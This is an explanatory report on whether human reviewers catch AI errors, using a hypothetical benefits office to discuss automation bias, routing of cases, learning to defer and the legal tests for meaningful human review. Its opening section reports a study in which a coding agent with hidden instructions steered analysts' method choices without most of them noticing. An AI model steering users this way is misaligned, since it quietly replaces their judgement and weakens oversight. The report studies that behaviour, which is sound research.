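A reviewer who catches every factual error may still leave the important choices to the machine. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts working with Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme helped farms and to recommend expanding or ending it. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran the study. The analysts made four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, and each had two defensible options.

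A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. It had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

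The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's direct lean towards expanding or ending the programme moved recommendations by 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned leans predicted 82% of recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

The study measures influence and gives no catch rate, because both options were defensible and following a good argument for either one isn't a mistake. The analysts also knew the methods but not the farming business, and the agent had been told to take sides. Agents may favor certain options even without being told to. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use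 the same agent, its preferences could end up in all of their reports, and a reviewer looking for errors would find nothing to correct.

People's own accounts are little help in detecting this influence. More than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the AI agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result without AI. A manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' house valuations as strongly as students', but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

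### Judging first, explanations and warnings

One proposed remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several forms with 199 online participants, who had to replace ingredients in meals. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than simple explanations did, although participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

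In the final block of the heart-sound study, physicians who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study had 48 physicians, so some of that gap may be chance, but there is no sign of the expected benefit from judging first.

The two results may differ because judging first helps only if people's own judgement is good and they stick to it. Someone who can tell which ingredient is unhealthy has a sound reason to reject a bad suggestion, but a physician who is unsure about a faint murmur may record a guess and then abandon it. Having an opinion often didn't stop the analysts in Anthropic's trial from deferring to the agent either. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. This isn't a test of cognitive forcing, though, because they weren't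 randomly assigned to take a side first.

The office could measure how accurate its reviewers are without the system to find out whether having them judge cases before seeing its output is likely to help. Even if reviewers then switch to the system's answer, the office could use their recorded first answers to count how often they abandoned a correct decision.

Explanations help if reviewers can use them to tell right answers from wrong ones, which would raise d′. An explanation that makes every answer more convincing only raises the threshold for objecting. Anthropic's trial illustrates this danger, because the agent argued effectively for whichever side the coin flip had assigned it and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first.

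Confidence scores could help in the same way if they are low mainly when the system is wrong. In the pathology study, all six cases that both the model and a pathologist got wrong had low scores. Before relying on the scores, a hospital would need to know how many correct answers also had low scores. If there were hundreds, pathologists would soon learn to ignore low scores.

General warnings have mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias, though the task was simulated and the participants weren't medical experts. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Even when a general warning works, it applies equally to right and wrong answers. It mostly lowers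 the threshold for overriding the system, so reviewers will probably override more correct answers too.

### Error rates in the laboratory

Most of these experiments used systems that were wrong too often for any organisation to knowingly buy. The mammogram suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, planted errors in three of six cases. Researchers use high error rates to save time, because at an error rate of 4% a reviewer would have to check about 300 claims to encounter 12 errors.

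Such experiments can show that wrong advice causes mistakes. The radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why they did so badly when it was wrong. Experienced and inexperienced readers saw the same images and advice, so difficulty alone is also unlikely to explain any difference between the two groups.

The benefits office can't predict its own catch rate from the experiments. Errors are less frequent in ordinary work than in the experiments, so reviewers have less reason to be suspicious and may catch a smaller share of errors while making fewer false overrides. But they know their system and its usual faults, can look up a claimant's history or ask a colleague, and may take more care when a real person is affected. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

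The more serious gap in the evidence is on false overrides, because most of this research is about the errors people let through. At an error rate of 4%, one additional percentage point of false overrides adds 96 errors a month, and the reviewers would have to raise their catch rate by 24 percentage points to offset them.

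## Deciding which cases reach a person

If the benefits office's reviewers catch 60% of the system's errors and override 5% of its correct decisions, having them check every claim raises the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 640 a month. The office would make fewer errors without them. It might make fewer still by sending them only some of the claims, but only if a person and a system together can outperform the better of the two alone.

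### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

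The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. If the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One study in the analysis used the same design for different tasks and shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
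| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks with a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing a claim. They gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing, but the gain could be due to chance.

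Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. In 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. They fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52), or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern has held despite a large change in the technology. But only 54 of the 451 experiments had measured the AI alone, and results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

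Two other recent studies report gains from combining people and AI. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day data-science contest with 17 challenges, such as predicting which patients would return to hospital. The 29 teams could use any AI tools. The best team scored 0.860 on a rank-based scale where 1 means first place in every challenge. Eight AI systems working without people scored between 0.183 and 0.510, which would have placed them between 9th and 14th.

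Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration beats either people or AI alone. However, the contest had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the teams did better than people alone. The comparison with AI alone was also uneven, because the coding agents had ten minutes per challenge while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions. The organisers had also designed the data so that generic methods would do badly. The best team was far ahead, but every AI system beat the median team, which scored 0.156.

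The other study concerns Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can look through an AI system's recommended candidates before searching the CV database, or skip the list. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covered 58,765 vacancies. It divided the contact rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.854 when they used it. If Jobindex had contacted the system's top candidates directly, the ratio would have been 0.699.

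Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The small gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may therefore come from differences between the vacancies rather than from the AI. The comparison with AI alone is firmer because it uses the same vacancies. Where recruiters used the list, the system's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.710. But the study measured gender balance among all available CVs, and doesn't show whether recruiters using the list found better candidates. Kaya works for Jobindex.

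### Different errors and knowing when to defer

A person and a system together can do better than either alone only if they make different errors. Suppose the office's system gets 400 of 10,000 claims wrong and its caseworkers, deciding alone, would get 600 wrong. If the errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 24 claims, so an office that always picked the right answer when they disagreed would make 24 errors a month. If the caseworkers' errors include all 400 of the system's, choosing between the two answers can't reduce the errors below 400.

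Even if the caseworkers and the system make different errors, someone has to know whose answer to use when they disagree. Always siding with the caseworkers, for example, would leave all 600 of their errors.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what the person has to get right. Assume that the person leaves an answer alone when both agree on it. The combination then beats both members exactly when two conditions hold:

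- When the person overrules the machine, the person is right more often than the machine.
- When the person gives way, the machine is right more often than the person.

The office's reviewers fail the first condition, which is equivalent to the break-even condition. They overrule the system 720 times a month and are right in only 240 of those cases.

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The combination beat both members in three of the seven. Their counts show how a study of knee scans, which found no gain, differed from one of bowel videos, which did:

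| | Knee scans | Bowel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% right | 77% right |
| AI alone | 80% right | 73% right |
| Final decisions | 77% right | 80% right |
| Clinicians switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 16% | 77% |
| Clinicians switched when they were right and the AI was wrong | 9% | 36% |

The clinicians watching bowel videos changed many of their correct answers, but they were far more likely to change wrong ones. Those reading knee scans rarely changed their answers.

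In the four studies without a gain, clinicians seem to have deferred to the AI too little rather than too much, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians who were right kept their answer against a wrong AI about 85% to 91% of the time, but those who were wrong also kept theirs against a right AI in 59% to 84% of cases. Campagner and colleagues instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

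People may need to find out whether they or the AI was right before they can learn when to defer to it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Human-AI combinations tended to do better in studies that told participants the correct outcome. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. These differences between studies are tentative, but they suggest a problem for the benefits office, whose reviewers rarely learn how a claim turned out.

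Pooling several answers makes the result less dependent on one person's judgement. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the people and the systems made different errors, which partly cancelled out. The best groups contained several people and several systems, so using such groups for 10,000 claims a month would be expensive.

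### Choosing the claims to review

Routing, the rule that decides which cases go to a reviewer, lets the office use its staff where they help most. It works in three steps:

1. **Score every claim.** The score can reflect the system's confidence, the stakes or the claim's novelty. A refusal that would leave a family without income has high stakes. A claim under a rule introduced last week is novel, so the system's past accuracy says little about it.
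2. **Set a threshold from the reviewers' capacity.** At five minutes a claim, 167 hours of staff time is enough for about 2,000 claims. The threshold is then the score of the claim ranked 2,000th.
3. **Send the rest through.** Letters for the other 8,000 claims go out unchecked.

The MASAI trial used a similar rule when a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

Suppose the office's 2,000 highest-scoring claims contain 280 of the 400 errors. The reviewers fix 60% of those, or 168, and override 5% of the 1,720 correct decisions, which adds 86 errors. That leaves 400 − 168 + 86 = 318. If the office picks 2,000 claims at random instead, they contain about 80 errors, and the same reviewers do harm:

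| Claims reviewed | Error rate in the queue | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 2,000 with the highest scores | 14% | 168 | 86 | 318 |
| 2,000 at random | 4% | 48 | 96 | 448 |
| All 10,000 | 4% | 240 | 480 | 640 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, and the two queues of 2,000 take equally long to review and differ only in their error rates. Because these reviewers' catch rate is 12 times their rate of false overrides, they fix as many errors as they introduce, on average, when claims have a 1 in 13 (7.7%) chance of being wrong. Reviewing claims below that threshold adds errors on average.

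So the office shouldn't always use all its review capacity. The 8,000 unrouted claims contain 120 errors, a rate of 1.5%. If the office hired enough staff to review those claims too, they would fix 72 errors and introduce 394 new ones. It would do better to stop routing claims at the reviewers' capacity or at the 7.7% mark, whichever comes first.

This calculation assumes that reviewers perform equally well on every queue. But people tend to object more readily when errors are common, and claims that are hard for the system may also be hard for reviewers. The office needs to measure the catch rate and false overrides on routed claims before it relies on the figure of 318.

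### Errors worth a reviewer's time

Two claims that are equally likely to be wrong may not deserve equal attention. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking each case by

review value = r × c × h / q,

where r is the probability that the answer is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could fix it, h is the harm it would do and q is the cost of reviewing it. Suppose one claim has a 40% chance of being wrong, but sorting it out takes an hour and succeeds a quarter of the time. Another has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer can almost always fix it in five minutes by checking a payslip. If the harm is equal, an hour spent on claims like the first fixes 0.1 errors on average, and an hour on claims like the second fixes about 2.4.

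Park and colleagues compared ranking by risk with ranking by review value on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, both rankings selected almost entirely wrong answers. But about 102 of those selected by review value could be corrected mechanically from the evidence, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk.

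No human reviewers took part, and the researchers assigned the values for harm and ease of correction themselves. The method also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, including every answer in the main example that had overstated how widely a finding applied. A benefits office that ranked claims this way might correct many arithmetic mistakes but send out complicated wrong refusals without review. The formula doesn't count false overrides, so the office would still need its 7.7% limit.

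### From selective prediction to learning to defer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough and abstains otherwise. The idea goes back to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970, according to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023). Researchers judge such a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. With 2,000 claims routed, the office's system has a coverage of 80% and an error rate of 1.5%. A higher confidence threshold usually lowers both.

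Neither number reflects what happens to the cases the system passes on. Classic versions give each abstention a fixed penalty, as though a person would handle every case equally well. Learning to defer, introduced in 2018, takes the human expert's decisions into account when choosing which cases to pass on.

The two methods can pick opposite cases. Suppose the office has 100 claims that turn on savings and 100 that turn on self-employed income, and can pass on only 100:

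| Type of claim | System right | Caseworkers right |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 90% | 97% |
| Self-employed income | 70% | 60% |

The system alone makes 40 errors. If its confidence matches its accuracy, selective prediction sends the self-employed claims to the caseworkers, and total errors rise to 50. Learning to defer sends them the savings claims, on which they are more accurate than the system, and total errors fall to 33.

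The method needs data on how well people perform on each kind of case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes training examples with recorded expert answers and conditions that stay the same afterwards. If the recorded answers come from senior caseworkers but new recruits do the reviewing, the method will send the wrong claims to reviewers. The paper also warns that error rates may differ between groups of people and that it may be unclear whether the model or the person is accountable.

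An organisation that buys a finished system can use a post-hoc method, which learns when to defer to a person without changing the system. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses two further complications. When reviewers are busy, each extra case makes others wait, so the harm from deferring depends on the length of the queue. And a system that learns from reviewers' corrections gets them only for the cases it defers, so it can't learn from its errors in the cases it keeps.

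### When the system is confidently wrong

Routing by confidence fails if the system is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three small open models questions about company accounts, then repeated each question eight times. Wang counted an answer as confident if all eight repeat answers matched it. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong.

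For the model Qwen3-8B, confident errors made up 19% of all answers and unconfident errors made up 11%. A rule that sent only inconsistent answers to a person would therefore have missed the confident errors, which were nearly two-thirds of all errors.

Wang compared other ways to choose 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers for human review. Choosing at random caught 20% of the errors, and asking the model whether its answer was true caught 37%. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, caught 45%. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, even a perfect ranking could have caught only about two-thirds of the errors. The probe improved on the other two methods, but it needs access to the model's internals and worked less well when Wang applied it to a different set of financial questions.

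Passing a case on is also of little use if the next decision-maker makes the same mistake. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) studied routing questions from small language models to larger ones. On a multilingual reasoning test, the small models got 63% to 86% of answers wrong even in the fifth of questions where they were most confident. The larger models corrected only 16% to 22% of those errors. People may do better than a larger model from the same family, but an office can't assume they will.

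### One threshold, very different queues

Even a small change in how an organisation sets up a model can change which cases a person sees. In *Beyond accuracy*, a November 2026 study of AI in public services, Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight set-ups that differed in details such as whether the prompt contained examples. Accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%.

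Yorke then applied one rule to all eight: flag an answer for human review if its score is below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Two of the set-ups show what this means for the errors:

| Set-up | Flagged | Accuracy overall | Accuracy of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Model reasons before answering | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

About two-thirds of the wrong answers would have gone to a reviewer in the default set-up, but fewer than 2% would have when the model reasoned first. An organisation using either set-up could truthfully say that a person reviews uncertain answers.

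Part of the difference comes from how Yorke extracted the score, which was the model's probability for a topic code at one point in its output. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer. The result therefore shows that a threshold can't be reused in a different set-up without checking what it catches, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Sending reviewers a fixed share of cases, such as the lowest-scoring 20%, would keep the workload steady, but it wouldn't help catch errors if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

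Sending cases to a person only when the set-ups disagree would also miss errors. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same topic and the human coders gave a different one. Some of those may be the coders' mistakes, since a question can touch on several topics.

Yorke didn't observe any reviewers. The study shows which answers would have reached them under each set-up, but not how many errors they would have corrected or how many correct answers they would have changed. A larger queue isn't necessarily better, as the office's random queue shows.

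### Testing people and systems together

Since the result depends on the person, the system and the rule that connects them, some researchers want to test all three together. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual practice of comparing an AI system with a human baseline encourages developers to replace people. They argue that testing human–AI teams would instead reward systems that ask useful questions, indicate when they are uncertain and help people learn. They cite research in which the most accurate AI wasn't the best teammate, because people couldn't predict when it would fail.

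Recruiting new participants to test every new model would be expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose cheap tests of the AI alone for basic screening, simulated people for early design work, and real participants for systems close to release. They accept that simulated people probably show too little fatigue, bias and variety to replace real ones. A team's score also depends partly on how skilled its members are at using AI, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring that skill and having the same people work under several conditions.

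They are right that the office can't predict its results from two separate accuracy figures. Caseworkers who are 94% accurate and a system that is 96% accurate could together leave anything from a few dozen errors a month to more than the system makes alone. But a team score without separate baselines can be just as misleading. In the hotel-review task, people with AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone, but four points less accurate than the AI alone. Most of the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* couldn't have detected such a shortfall because they never tested the AI alone.

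Kulveit and colleagues would keep separate tests and include them in the first experiment they propose. Software developers would work on real problems alone, with AI in real time, or by handing work back and forth with it, and the AI would also work alone. The benefits office could do the same with a sample of claims whose correct answers it knows, testing caseworkers alone, the system alone, and the two together under the routing rule it plans to use. Comparing the two separate baselines by type of claim would also show where caseworkers are more accurate than the system, which the office has to know to route the right claims to them.

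## What the law counts as human review

The routing rule that left the benefits office with 318 errors also means that 8,000 letters a month go out without anyone reading them. Whether this is legal depends on what the law in the office's country counts as human review.

Human review has two legal roles. In data protection law, it can mean that the special rules for solely automated decisions don't apply. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems, even if a person makes every final decision.

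### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22(1), quoted in the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

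*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three exceptions. An organisation may make such an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits office would normally need an authorising law, because claimants have no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent if they need the money. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

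Under guidance from EU and UK regulators, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a caseworker approves it without reading it, so an organisation can't avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, stated in guidelines first adopted in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interpreted the article the same way in *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, where the test is whether someone reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to alter it, or just applies it.

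In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for failing to inform drivers properly. The fine is the largest so far under Article 22, but it doesn't show how much human review is enough. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022.

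*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber because its automated decisions involved no human intervention at all. Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If the finding stands, it will confirm that decisions made without any human review fall short of the legal requirement, which few people doubted. A 2025 draft from the Dutch authority went further and would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

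### When the score is the decision

Often a person makes the final decision but relies on a score produced elsewhere. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed it to a bank, which decided whether to lend. A German court asked whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

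The Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning. An insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Treating the score only as preparation and the bank's act as the decision would leave a gap in legal protection and create a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

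An organisation therefore can't rely on having a person at the end of the process if the score has effectively settled the matter. It is hard to decide what counts as drawing strongly on the score. The ruling refers to how often the outcome follows the score, but agreement can be high either because reviewers defer to the system or because the system is usually right. The benefits office's system makes 700 refusals a month, 300 of them wrong, so a perfect reviewer would overturn 43% of them. Reviewers who confirm nearly all of these refusals are clearly relying on the system. But only 100 of its 9,300 approvals are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would confirm about 99% of them and would look much like someone who confirmed every approval without checking. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, a regulator needs to know how many of the wrong decisions the reviewer confirmed.

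### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK had its own copy of Article 22 until 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A writes into statute the regulators' interpretation that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", as quoted in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The law on police and other law-enforcement data, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now has the same test, but it counts a legal effect only if it is adverse. Article 22A has no such limit, and the ICO's examples of legal effects include approving a benefit as well as refusing one.

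The consequences of failing the test have also changed. The ICO describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Most solely automated decisions are now allowed if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would matter to an office that handles disability claims.

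In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO says that a person whose involvement is meaningful should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

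The person should apply these criteria to every decision before the organisation acts on it. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens before the system decides anyone's case. The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved.

Under this reading, the rules on solely automated decisions cover the 8,000 claims that the benefits office's routing rule leaves unreviewed, but not the 2,000 that reviewers examine properly. A UK office could still use the routing rule if it offers the safeguards and meets any conditions on sensitive data. An office in an EU country would need a law that authorises the 8,000 unreviewed decisions, even though reviewing every claim would raise the number of errors from 318 to 640.

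The guidance was apparently still a draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation was due to close on 29 May, and Hogan Lovells (2026), a law firm, reported that the final version was expected in the summer. But ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, lists "forthcoming AI and ADM [automated decision-making] guidance products" among its next steps. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on the subject, which the guidance will inform (ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026)). The statutory test is already law, but for now the five criteria are only the regulator's proposed interpretation of it.

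### Employers who thought they were reviewing

Some organisations seem to fail the test without realising it. On the same day as the draft guidance, the ICO published findings on automated recruitment tools, based on its work with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The tools score how well applicants fit a job, and hiring managers then choose who goes forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers regarded the tools as decision support, but that the evidence suggested the decisions were solely automated.

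One case study describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and has been trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject the candidates.

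This pattern of attention also determines which errors a reviewer can find. A manager who studies only the green candidates may notice an unsuitable one but will miss any good candidate the tool marked red. If the benefits office's caseworkers checked approvals carefully but accepted refusals without checking them, they could catch up to 100 wrong approvals a month but none of the 300 wrong refusals. A busy reviewer has the least reason to open the files of rejected applicants and refused claimants, who most need a review.

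The ICO's findings come from a few dozen employers, so they can't establish how common the problem is across the country. But they show that a policy of reviewing everyone can fail when many applications arrive at once, even when reviewers have the access and training to carry it out. The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or treat the decisions as automated, with the required safeguards. An employer who chooses the second option can acknowledge that nobody reviewed the red candidates. This is harder in the EU, where an employer needs one of the three exceptions to make solely automated rejections.

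### California's human involvement exception

California's definition of automated decision-making technology depends on how much humans are involved in the decision. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the rules cover technology that uses computation to "replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. If its reviewers are sufficiently involved, the technology falls outside the definition and the duties attached to its use don't apply.

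Under rules that California's privacy regulator finalised in July 2025, the reviewer has to meet three conditions. In National Law Review's paraphrase of the first two, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, and must analyse it together with other relevant information. The reviewer must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. The rules bind businesses, so they would cover a private insurer but not a public benefits office.

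### Oversight as a duty under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems by how risky their use is. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing creditworthiness and recruiting staff. The Act divides responsibility for overseeing a high-risk system between the provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

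The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot malfunctions;
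- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A provider therefore can't ensure proper oversight just by supplying a good override button, because a deployer might forbid its staff to press it or give them no time to read a case.

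Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In a benefits system, a supervisor who monitors the queue and can stop letters might satisfy Article 14, but any decisions the supervisor never looked at would still be solely automated under the GDPR.

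Article 14 requires the provider to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how many errors they may miss. Awareness doesn't guarantee better decisions, and general warnings have had mixed results in experiments.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III uses in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it in July 2026. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Commission's official timeline gives the same dates.

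The Act will cover systems already in use on those dates only if someone significantly changes their design, except that public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office in the EU that installs its system in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore run it for almost three years before Article 14 applies, although Article 22 of the GDPR applies from the first day.

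### How the tests compare

| | GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | UK Article 22A, ICO draft | California | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the output | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use it | Can interpret it and knows the system's limits |
| Access to other information | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | Any other relevant information | Not specified |
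| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision | To make or change the decision | To override the output or stop the system |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | Before the decision takes effect | While making the decision | While the system is in use |

All four require the reviewer to have authority, but they differ on what the reviewer must look at. Suppose the office's system refuses a claim because a payslip is missing from the file. A reviewer who rechecks the same file will probably agree with the refusal. That check might satisfy the ICO's last criterion, which refers to the data on which the decision was based, although the ICO says its list isn't exhaustive. California's wording is better here because it directs the reviewer to other relevant information, such as the claimant's earlier payslips.

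None of the four tests sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum rate of false overrides. The benefits office's reviewers could meet all four on every claim and still add more errors than they correct.

### Green's objection

Ben Green's criticism is based on that gap between legal review and useful review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies ask of them. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, so adding a reviewer doesn't remove the harm. It also makes a flawed system easier to defend, because an agency can point to the human check when it adopts the system and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people see human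 oversight "as a panacea".

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The best reply is that review can add evidence the system never had. A claimant who contests a refusal can produce the missing payslip or explain an unusual month's income, so the reviewer doesn't need to be better than the system at judging the original file. A rule against token review can also expose a flawed process instead of legitimising it, as the ICO's work with employers did. If nobody can oversee a high-risk system effectively, Article 14 makes that a fault in the provider's design, so Green's evidence could become grounds for enforcement.

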